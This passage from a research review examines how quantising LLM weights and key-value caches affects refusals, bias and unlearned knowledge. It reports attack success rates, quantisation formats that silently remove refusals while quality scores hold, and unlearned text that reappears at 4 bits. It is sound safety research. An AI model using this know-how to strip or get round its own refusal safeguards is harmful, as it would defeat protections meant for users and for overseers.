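The methods described so far are all post-training quantisation, which takes a finished model and needs at most a few hours and a small amount of data. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding in training, so that the model learns weights that still work once rounded. It takes much more compute, and because rounding has no useful gradient, the training must use an approximate one. The training data also changes the model, so any effect on refusals may come from the data as well as from the rounding.

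Some developers now publish their models at low precision from the start. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 with 8-bit floating-point weights, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of the weights in MXFP4. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) uses a 4-bit format during the main training run.

For such models, the developer can run safety tests on the exact weights that people download. But there may be no public full-precision version to compare them with, and converting the weights to 16 bits does not restore lost detail. Users can also convert the model to another low-precision format, which rounds the weights again.

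### How rounding errors reach the output

Suppose rounding changes a layer's weights from W to W + E, and errors in earlier layers have changed its input from x to x + e. Leaving out the bias and the non-linear function, the layer then computes

(W + E)(x + e) = Wx + Ex + We + Ee

A layer with rounded weights computes (W + E)(x + e) = Wx + Ex + We + Ee, where E is the rounding error in the weights W and e is the error already in the input x. Wx is the correct output. Ex is the new error from rounding this layer's weights, and it grows with the size of the input. We is the error passed on from earlier layers, and Ee is usually small. Each layer adds a new error to those it receives, and the combined error reaches the logits.

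Rounding errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. If an output adds up 4,096 inputs of similar size and the rounding errors are independent, the combined error is typically about 64 times that of a single weight, rather than 4,096 times. This helps explain why 8-bit rounding changes so little on average. However, the rounded weights are the same for every prompt, so an input that the errors affect badly once will be affected again.

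In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted how often quantisation changed the choices of two models that pick one answer from a fixed list. On 2,400 questions, the usual 8-bit GGUF format changed 0.88% of the smaller model's choices and 1.04% of the larger one's. Among 4-bit formats, Q4_K_M changed 5.79% and 3.50%, and NVFP4, with activations quantised too, changed 5.79% and 5.67%. For comparison, restarting the server, switching software or changing the batch size changed between 0 and 0.92% of choices.

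Most of the changed answers were to questions where the original model was unsure. Before quantisation, the smaller model gave its best answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the full set of 31,275 questions, but these questions accounted for 90% of the changes under Q4_K_M. Many of the changes had little net effect on accuracy. In the larger model, Q4_K_M changed 1,000 answers on the full set: 436 became wrong, 430 became right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six correct answers.

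A chat model chooses every token in its reply, and rounding the weights can change some of those choices. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token reply would have a 63% chance of at least one change. Many changes would affect only the wording, but one at the start of a reply could determine whether the model refuses or answers.

### Quality at different bit widths

Kurt compared 13 GGUF formats on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows some of them, with bits per weight calculated from the file sizes. The average covers five tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness.

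| Format | Bits per weight | Mathematics | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 77.6 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 78.5 | 69.4 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 77.4 | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 75.7 | 68.0 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.2 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 8.96 |

The 8-bit build scores almost the same as the original, and Q4_K_M scores only slightly lower. The small gains at 5 bits are probably noise. At the lowest precision, the mathematics score falls by more than nine points, while the average falls by four. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other builds. Perplexity rose by less than 0.8% at Q8_0 and by up to 6.4% at Q4_K_M, while task accuracy stayed stable. None of these tests measured refusals.

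Whether a model breaks depends on more than the number of bits. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexities above 1,000 below 3 bits for models of 7 to 70 billion weights, using the methods it tested. Yet Frantar and colleagues had quantised OPT-175B to 2 bits with a perplexity of 9.58 using groups of 128 weights and 8.94 using groups of 32. Larger models generally tolerate quantisation better. Chang and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on more data tolerate it worse, which may be one reason newer models break at higher bit widths than OPT did.

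### Why some inputs suffer most

Chang and colleagues measured how much 3- and 4-bit quantisation worsened four models' predictions on 10,000 web documents. Different quantisation methods tended to do the most harm to the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors across 50 pairs of methods. Switching methods may therefore do little to improve predictions on the worst-affected inputs.

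Their explanation involves RMSNorm, a step that rescales a list of activations to a standard overall size and then multiplies each one by a learned factor. In the later layers, those factors shrink many of the largest outliers. If a list has one outlier of 100 and three ordinary values of 1, rescaling turns the ordinary values into about 0.02. If the outlier is only 10, they become about 0.2. When an input has weaker outliers, the next layer therefore receives larger ordinary values, which multiply the rounding errors in more of the weights.

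To find where the damage arises, the researchers then tested the 10% of documents with the largest errors. In a 12-billion-weight Mistral model, 3-bit quantisation had raised perplexity on these documents from 5.60 to 8.67. Restoring the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05. Replacing the activations that control how much information passes through each layer in the upper half of the model lowered it to 6.13. The damage therefore came mainly from error that had built up in the activations, not from the low precision of the last layers' weights.

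The worst-affected documents were not unusual. They covered all 24 topics in the classification, and documents that the original model predicted poorly had small quantisation errors on average. Hooker and colleagues found a different pattern in image classifiers, where pruning mainly harmed performance on difficult images. Chang and colleagues' result also weakens the argument that quantisation must harm refusals because harmful requests are rare. However, they did not test harmful requests, so their results do not show that refusals survive quantisation.

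### Two ways a low-bit model can fail

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, found that 2-bit and 4-bit quantisation cause different kinds of failure. They quantised Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and asked it to complete simple statements of fact, such as a country's capital. Of the 7,777 statements that the original model completed correctly, the 4-bit version got 2,116 wrong, or 27%. In three other models the share was about 12%. These losses are much larger than Kurt's benchmark scores for an 8-billion-weight Llama model would suggest, perhaps because the test counted only the most probable next token and gave no list of answers to choose from.

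At 4 bits, the right answer usually remained among the model's top few candidates. Zhou and colleagues copied activations from the original model into the early layers of the 4-bit model, at the last token of the subject's name. This often restored the right answer, so the later layers could evidently still use the information. The researchers call this "signal degradation", meaning that the computation still works but accumulated errors weaken the result.

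Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits raised the average to only 4.25 bits per weight and recovered 68% of the correct answers lost to quantisation. Amplifying the model's most confident layer as well raised this to 75%. Both percentages cover only those lost answers, so they do not count any correct answers that the repair might have made wrong.

At 2 bits, the right answer fell thousands of places in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model tended to produce common words such as "the". Copying in the original activations did not help, because the 2-bit layers could not process even correct inputs. In more than 30% of cases, rounding reversed the sign of the numbers that switch parts of a layer on or off. The researchers call this failure computation collapse. Quantising only the first two layers to 2 bits, and leaving the others at 16, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on statements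 that the 4-bit model still completed correctly. With the first six layers at 2 bits, accuracy fell to 2.5%.

A collapsed model may fulfil few harmful requests simply because it can no longer write a coherent answer. Losing refusals matters more in a model with signal degradation, which can still write fluently and give useful help.

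## The case that quantisation weakens refusal

There are two arguments that ordinary quantisation should weaken refusal. First, quantisation methods preserve a model's general output but do nothing specific to preserve refusals. Second, safety training may change the weights so little that rounding erases the change.

The first argument describes the standard methods correctly. GPTQ and AWQ are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original on general text, and plain rounding uses no text at all. None of them penalises a lost refusal. Refusals would still survive if every layer's output stayed close to the original on every input, but GPTQ and AWQ only minimise the average error over their calibration data. Suppose one way of rounding a layer gives an error of 1 on all inputs, and another gives 0.9 on ordinary text and 5 on harmful requests. If the calibration data contain no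 harmful requests, these two methods will select the second.

### Whether rounding erases a small change

Suppose the rounding step is 0.02 and safety training has raised a weight from 0.100 to 0.106. Both values round to 0.10, so the quantised weight is the same as it would be without the safety training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, use this reasoning to explain why some fine-tuning disappears at 4 bits, arguing that a change must exceed the step to show up in the quantised model.

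That is too strict, because a small change can carry a weight near a boundary across it. A weight that rises from 0.108 to 0.114 crosses the boundary at 0.11, so its rounded value goes from 0.10 to 0.12. If the original weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.006 carries 0.006 / 0.02 = 30% of them across one. The rounded values of those weights change by 0.02 and the rest do not change, so the average change is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, the same as before rounding.

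Rounding therefore preserves the average change but disturbs its pattern. For a change d smaller than the step s, the random error in each weight's change has a standard deviation of

√(d(s − d))

In the example, this error is about 0.0092, or 1.5 times the change. Much of it cancels when a layer adds up many weights. If an output depends on 4,096 equal inputs and every change pushes it the same way, the remaining error is about 2% of the intended effect. With a change of only 0.0001 per weight, it is about 22%. If the changes partly cancel for a particular input, the error can be larger than the effect.

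If the weights were already at permitted values before safety training, for example because someone had quantised the model earlier, rounding with the same steps would undo any change smaller than half a step. This is because each weight would have started in the middle of its rounding interval.

### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

The best evidence that quantisation can undo fine-tuning comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as the text of a copyrighted book. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging other abilities. In the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues cite, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, peaks at 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

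Zhang and colleagues trained models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, applied six unlearning methods, and then quantised the resulting models. The table shows results for one method on the novels. The score measures how closely the model reproduces the books word for word, so lower scores mean more successful unlearning.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
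| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

After unlearning, the 8-bit model still could not reproduce most of the text, but the 4-bit model could reproduce nearly as much as the model from before unlearning could at 4 bits. Quantising a model never trained on the text did not make it reproduce the text, so unlearning must have hidden the text without removing it. Across the four unlearning methods designed to protect other knowledge, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding.

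Quantisation also reversed a side effect of unlearning. The model in the table had lost some knowledge about the novels that it was supposed to keep. Quantising it to 4 bits raised its score on that material from 33.7 to 51.3, compared with 50.5 for the original model at 4 bits. Random damage would probably not bring both scores so close to those of the quantised original.

Another experiment suggests that the size of the change matters. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the targeted text. With one unlearning method, the score for reproducing the novels had risen from 22.6 at full precision to 70.9 at 4 bits without this modification. With it, the score fell from 17.6 to 16.1. However, larger changes can do other damage. With another method, the modification cut the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

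These results fit the idea that rounding erases the small weight changes made by unlearning, but they would also fit the idea that unlearning depends on a precise pattern of changes, which rounding disturbs. Counting how many weights still differ between the original and unlearned models after rounding would help separate the two explanations.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to refusals. Unlearning is designed to change the model as little as possible, while a developer's safety training is often part of much longer fine-tuning. A model that learned to refuse from a brief final round of training, such as one with 160 examples, may be more like an unlearned model.

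### Quantisation combined with fine-tuning

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly and concluded that every quantisation method they tried made models less safe. They tested four methods on two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ only quantises the model, while AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also fine-tune it. The paper also proposes a repair.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent. The fine-tuned builds in it used ten harmless examples from a public collection of conversations.

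| Method | Sampling | Llama-2 original | Llama-2 8-bit | Llama-2 4-bit | Gemma original | Gemma 8-bit | Gemma 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Altered | 29.8 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 9.4 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| AQLM | Plain | 0.3 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| LLM-QAT | Plain | 0.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| QLoRA | Plain | 0.3 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 9.2 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

For AWQ, the researchers changed the sampling settings, raising the temperature to 0.95, which makes less probable tokens more likely. This can weaken refusals even without quantisation, because a reply that does not open with a refusal may go on to comply. The original Llama-2 fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests in the plain test but 29.8% with altered sampling. The fair baseline for the 4-bit model's 42.4% is therefore 29.8%, not 0.3%, which makes the increase 12.6 percentage points. The like-for-like increase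 for Gemma is 8.5 points.

Even those increases are hard to attribute to rounding alone. The 8-bit AWQ builds were almost as vulnerable as the 4-bit ones, although an 8-bit step is about 18 times smaller. If rounding error were the main cause, 8-bit quantisation should have done far less harm. The 8-bit figure for Gemma is also uncertain, because the paper reports 15.1% in its text and 17.7% in its table.

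The other three methods mix the effects of quantisation and fine-tuning. Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals at full precision. The small gap between 8 and 4 bits, at most 2.3 points, suggests that fine-tuning caused most of the weakening here too. Fine-tuning the original models on the same ten examples without quantising them would show how much of it was due to fine-tuning.

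When the ten examples included harmful requests with harmful answers, the 4-bit Llama-2 builds fulfilled between 71% and 85% of the test requests. This is a reason to check the data when using a method that fine-tunes the model, but it provides little evidence about builds made by rounding alone.

### Refusals lost while quality holds

Kadadekar asked whether someone who checked only a quantised model's quality could miss a large loss of refusals. The study compared 51 versions of six models, each with about 1 to 7 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. Forty were in GGUF formats or served as uncompressed baselines, five used AWQ, and six used GPTQ. Each version answered 735 prompts testing quality and 468 testing safety. The safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and stereotypes.

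Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The quality score in the table measures how similar an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. Nine builds met the "hidden danger" definition, and the 2-bit Mistral narrowly missed it because its quality score fell by 2.12 points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
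|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, meaning they lost refusals but kept their quality. Two others, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. Only the two Qwen2.5-7B builds showed neither failure.

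The GGUF formats changed refusal rates much less than AWQ and GPTQ did. As scored by the judge model, refusal rates changed by no more than 2.73 points in builds using Q4_K_M or a higher-precision format. The largest change was 8.2 points for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar nevertheless rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after checking the other safety results, and recommends Q5_K_M only as a starting point for further tests.

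The table may overstate some of the losses. Four of the ten exceed the largest change measured by the judge model for the same format, so the table's refusal figures appear to come from a search for stock refusal phrases. That method misses refusals in unfamiliar words, and Kadadekar found that the most affected builds wrote longer refusals with more varied openings. By the judge model's measure, the Q3_K_S build lost at most 8.2 points and would not meet the 10-point threshold. The worst AWQ and GPTQ builds still lost more than 50 points by that measure, so the search method cannot explain the whole effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled a large sample of replies, none of the ten builds changed category.

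Differences in software may also have contributed to the drop in refusals. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds came from other programs and appear to share a baseline with the GGUF ones. Programs can format prompts differently, which can change how often a model refuses. Rounding would not normally improve quality by 8 points, so something else may have changed in the two Llama-3.2-1B builds that lost the most refusals. Running the original and quantised models in the same program with identical prompts would show whether software affected the results.

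Quality scores predicted safety poorly. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. With only six models, such a split would be common by chance, so it does not show that the models truly differ, but it gives no support for using quality scores as a substitute for safety measures. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) likewise found that instruction-following, refusal and compliance with deceptive prompts changed independently under quantisation.

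### Signs of lost refusals inside the model

Kadadekar also looked for internal signs that could identify dangerous builds without a full safety test. The search covered the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and the six 16-bit originals.

- The uncertainty of the model's first token changed about as much in dangerous builds as in others.
- The refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, hardly moved. Its similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every build, on a scale where 1 means identical.
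- Changes in the model's confidence had almost no relation to the risk score described below.
- Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as others, but this was equally true of safe and dangerous builds.

The last result suggests that rounding disturbs the parts of a model involved in refusal, but it does not explain why only some builds then stop refusing.

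A test based on the wording of refusals worked better. It compares four features of the original and quantised models' refusals: how many start with the most common opening, how many openings are unique, how evenly the openings are distributed, and how long the refusals are. The risk score is

RTSI = Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is the change in feature i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is a weight that depends on how closely the feature tracked lost refusals in the study. RTSI stands for Refusal Template Stability Index. With a cutoff of 0.10, the test flagged all ten dangerous builds and left 23 of the 45 quantised builds in a low-risk group.

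That result is promising, but Kadadekar chose the four features and the cutoff using the same builds that the test then sorted. Recalculating the weights without each build in turn gave the same result, but did not test the choice of features or cutoff. With only ten dangerous builds, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%. The share of unique openings was enough on its own to detect nine of the ten. The test also saves little work, because someone must still run harmful requests through both versions of the model to collect their refusals. Kadadekar says the test needs recalibration before use on other models or software.

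### Quantising the key-value cache

An operator can also weaken refusals without changing any weights, by quantising the key-value cache. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They kept the weights at 16 bits, stored the cache at lower precision, and used a safety classifier to label the replies. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance:

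flip rate = requests refused at 16 bits but fulfilled after quantisation / requests refused at 16 bits

The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between models. On AdvBench, a 4-bit cache flipped 90.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals, 15.2% of Mistral-7B's and 0.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Gemma-2-9B was almost unaffected at 3 bits, but 91.8% of its refusals flipped at 2 bits. Size gave some protection within the Mistral family, where a 24-billion-weight model withstood a 4-bit cache. A 2-bit cache still flipped 98.4% of the 72-billion-weight Qwen's refusals.

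Mistral-7B is the clearest case of a hidden loss of refusal, because its perplexity rose by only 3%. The Qwen result is less worrying than its flip rate suggests. At 6 bits, the model's perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold, and the share of instructions it followed had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. A model that damaged may neither refuse nor give useful help, and its operator would probably notice the damage.

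The researchers found a less obvious failure in vLLM, where storing Qwen-2.5-7B's cache in e5m2, an 8-bit floating-point format, flipped 30.3% of refusals. Another of vLLM's 8-bit floating-point formats, e4m3, flipped 7.1%, while a simulated 8-bit format with evenly spaced values flipped 0.2%. The e5m2 format uses five bits for the size of a number and two for its digits, so it can store only 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 between 1 and 2. The e4m3 format uses one more bit for the digits, which halves the gaps. An 8-bit cache can therefore be nearly harmless or quite damaging, depending on the format.

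#### Why large channels can crush refusals

Xu and colleagues propose the outlier problem described earlier as the explanation. A channel is one position in the lists of numbers that make up the cache, and some channels have much wider ranges than others. If all channels share a step, the channel with the widest range determines its size. For example, one channel might have a range of 100 and another, important for refusals, a range of 1. At 4 bits, the shared step is 100 / 15 ≈ 6.7, so all the values in the smaller channel may round to the same number. With its own step of 1 / 15 ≈ 0.067, that channel keeps 16 levels.

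Because the variance of rounding error is proportional to the square of the step, giving each channel its own step removes this share of the error in the refusal channels:

1 − (average squared range of the refusal channels) / (squared range of the widest channel)

In the example, this share is 1 − 1/10,000, or 99.99%. If the refusal channels are the widest ones, the share is close to zero, and separate steps do not help.

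To find out which case applies, the researchers quantise one layer at a time and identify the layer where this flips the most refusals. They then measure how much separate steps reduce the flip rate there. The reduction was 100% in Gemma-2-9B and 54.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They also count the sensitive layers, because fixing one layer is not enough if refusals depend on many. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor.

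The same reasoning could explain why the damage doesn't show up in perplexity. Perplexity reflects all the activations, whereas refusals may depend on a few directions in which the signal is weak. If those directions carry 1% of the average energy, the same amount of noise is 100 times as large relative to their signal. Xu and colleagues suggest that refusals are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable for this reason. But they chose that range to fit the observed gap between perplexity and refusals, so the gap is not independent evidence for it. In a companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, they argue that the arrangement of these directions depends on how developers fine-tune a model, not on its architecture.

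#### Smaller groups or more bits

The researchers remedied this in most of the models by giving each group of 64 channels its own quantisation step, and in others by keeping some layers of the cache at 16 bits. The table shows the effect on AdvBench at a bit width chosen for each model.

| Model | Cache bits | Flip rate before | Remedy | Flip rate after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
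| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Groups of 64 | 2.7% | about 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First two layers at 16 bits | 1.9% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | Groups of 64 | 7.6% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Groups of 64 | 7.3% | about 3% |

The wrong remedy can barely help, or even make the problem worse. Smaller quantisation groups lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate only from 90.3% to 88.2%, and in one test they made Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate 46% higher. Keeping Qwen's first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only its first two. Phi-3.5-mini needed so many layers at 16 bits that much of the memory saving was lost.

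The results are strong evidence that quantisation can weaken refusals when nothing else about the model changes. They apply most directly to operators who compress the cache, because a user who downloads a 4-bit model may still run it with a 16-bit cache.

### Harmful requests in other languages

Most tests of refusal use English. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) sent 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to three chat models, three times each. A judge model labelled every reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not a natural sentence). The table shows the percentage of safe replies for the two 4-bit methods.

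| Model | Format | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
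| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |

All six quantised builds gave fewer safe replies in Korean and Arabic. In English, three improved slightly, one barely changed, and the two Llama builds got worse. A developer who tested Qwen's GPTQ build only in English would see no loss, although its share of safe replies fell by about 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic.

Invalid replies also lower the percentage of safe replies, so not all of the drop came from harmful ones. Quantisation may have damaged the models' grasp of Korean and Arabic as well as their refusals. The largest losses, in the Llama GPTQ build, need particular caution because that build's accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, which suggests wider damage.

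The 8-bit methods usually did less harm. With LLM.int8(), the percentage of safe replies changed by at most 3.6 points in any language and rose in five of the nine comparisons. SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, worked on Llama and Qwen but made Gemma produce only invalid or irrelevant answers.

Al Hakim and colleagues note that developers often put less effort into aligning models in languages other than English, so refusals in those languages may already be weaker and easier to disturb. This explanation fits Llama, whose original version gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean requests, but not Qwen, which was nearly as safe in Korean and Arabic as in English and still lost several points under GPTQ.

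### Stereotypes at 3 bits

Fine-tuning also teaches chat models not to answer a question with a stereotype when they lack the facts. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) used 12,148 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, to measure whether this behaviour survives quantisation. Each question gives too little information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". For example, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which is bad with technology.

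Three models answered every question five times at each of five precisions. The researchers then counted the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotype but the quantised model chose it at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

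This count can only go up, because it starts from questions with no stereotyped answers. Random sampling probably explains some of the increase, but the low 8-bit figures suggest that it explains very little. Quantisation also reduced bias on questions where the original models had always chosen the stereotype, with the 3-bit models choosing it about 71% of the time. The net effect across all questions was still harmful, as stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

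Rath and Maliakkal describe the change as undetectable by standard quality measures, which is truer of 8-bit models than of 3-bit ones. Perplexity hardly changed at 8 bits, but rose by 2.8% to 10.5% at 4 bits and by 10% to 83% at 3 bits. Someone who measured perplexity would notice the damage to the 3-bit Phi model but might accept the 3-bit Mistral.

Quantisation can change individual answers in either direction. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that supported a hostile claim about Native American fathers at full precision and rejected it after 4-bit quantisation. Averages can hide such changes if those in opposite directions cancel out.

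Larger and newer models seem to be less affected by quantisation to about 4 bits. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and counted how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. Builds with at least 4.0 bits per weight did so about as often as the originals, with changes between −1.1 and +4.4 percentage points. Some of those builds were labelled "3-bit" but stored 4.0 or 4.3 bits per weight.

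At 2.8 bits and below, the share of answers that opposed the stereotype fell by 25 to 54 percentage points, but the reasons differed. The 2.8-bit Qwen often repeated the opening it was given, and among its answers that continued the article, the share fell by only 3 points. Gemma at 2.2 bits kept writing, and its share fell by 27.5 points when scored by the main judge model and 9.8 points when scored by a second. Gemma's refusals of directly harmful requests fell by only 5.7 points, so a refusal test alone would have missed most of the change that the main judge found.

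## The case that ordinary quantisation leaves refusal largely intact

Other researchers conclude that ordinary quantisation to 8 or 4 bits rarely weakens refusals much. They argue that a strongly aligned model refuses most harmful requests by a wide margin, so small rounding errors do not change the outcome. If so, serious losses should occur mainly at 2 or 3 bits, where the errors are large, or in models whose refusals were already weak.

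Suppose a reply can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. The margin, g, is the logit of the refusal token minus the logit of the compliant one. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token refuses whenever g is above zero. If rounding lowers g by 0.5, a model with g = 6 still refuses, while a model with g = 0.3 now complies. Kaya cites a 2026 paper in which Razan and Shivam found that the refusals that broke at 4 bits were the ones that were weakest in the original model.

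In Kadadekar's tests, GGUF builds preserved refusals much better than AWQ and GPTQ builds, which gives this case some support. The largest change in refusal rate among the GGUF builds was about the same at 4 bits (Q4_K_M) as at 8 bits. In Kaya's tests, no 8-bit build showed a significant change in refusal rate after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Nine models at three precisions

The broadest evidence for this view comes from Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families, each as a 16-bit original, an 8-bit GPTQ build and a 4-bit AWQ build, at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

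At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantisation. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, and with so many replies, that rise is far too large to be due to chance. Prasad and Pal call standard quantisation "usually safety-neutral" and consider 8- and 4-bit versions reasonable for strongly aligned models.

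The evidence linking weak alignment to large losses comes mostly from SmolLM3-3B, which may differ from the other models in more than alignment, such as in how well AWQ suits it. Quantising a strongly and a weakly aligned version of the same model would test the explanation directly. The study also used a different method at each bit width, so it cannot separate the effects of bit width and method.

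Prasad and Pal's results conflict most sharply with Kadadekar's on AWQ. Kadadekar rejected four of five AWQ builds after safety tests, whereas Prasad and Pal found no increase in attack success in seven of nine. The two studies tested different models, and Kadadekar's largest losses may partly reflect differences in software. Running both sets of tests on the same AWQ files would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the testing.

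### Sampling temperature as the larger risk

Prasad and Pal conclude that sampling temperature is a larger risk than quantisation. A higher temperature, T, makes less probable tokens more likely because the software divides each logit zᵢ by T before converting the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the chance of starting a compliant answer in the two-token example is 1 / (1 + exp(g / T)). The table shows this chance for a refusal with a margin of 2 and for the same refusal if quantisation lowers the margin to 1.8.

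| Temperature | Margin of 2 | Margin of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 1.0 | 11.9% | 14.2% |

Here temperature matters much more than rounding. Rounding would matter more if its error were large enough to make the margin negative, because the model would then comply even at T = 0.

A model sampled at a higher temperature may refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. Prasad and Pal measure this instability with a metric called DFR. Among vulnerable models, DFR rose sharply with temperature and reached 53.0% at T = 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed modestly.

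*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses a similar measure, the flip rate, which is the share of prompts whose replies do not all receive the same label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply"). Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. Between temperatures 0 and 1.0, the flip rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma-3-12B. The flips at temperature 0 came from small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and from inconsistent judging.

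Instability can be high while attack success stays low. Suppose a model fulfils a request on 5% of attempts and otherwise refuses. The chance of seeing both outcomes is about 23% in five attempts and 64% in twenty, but the attack success rate is 5% either way. A flip rate therefore depends on the number of samples, so Larsen's percentages are not directly comparable with Prasad and Pal's.

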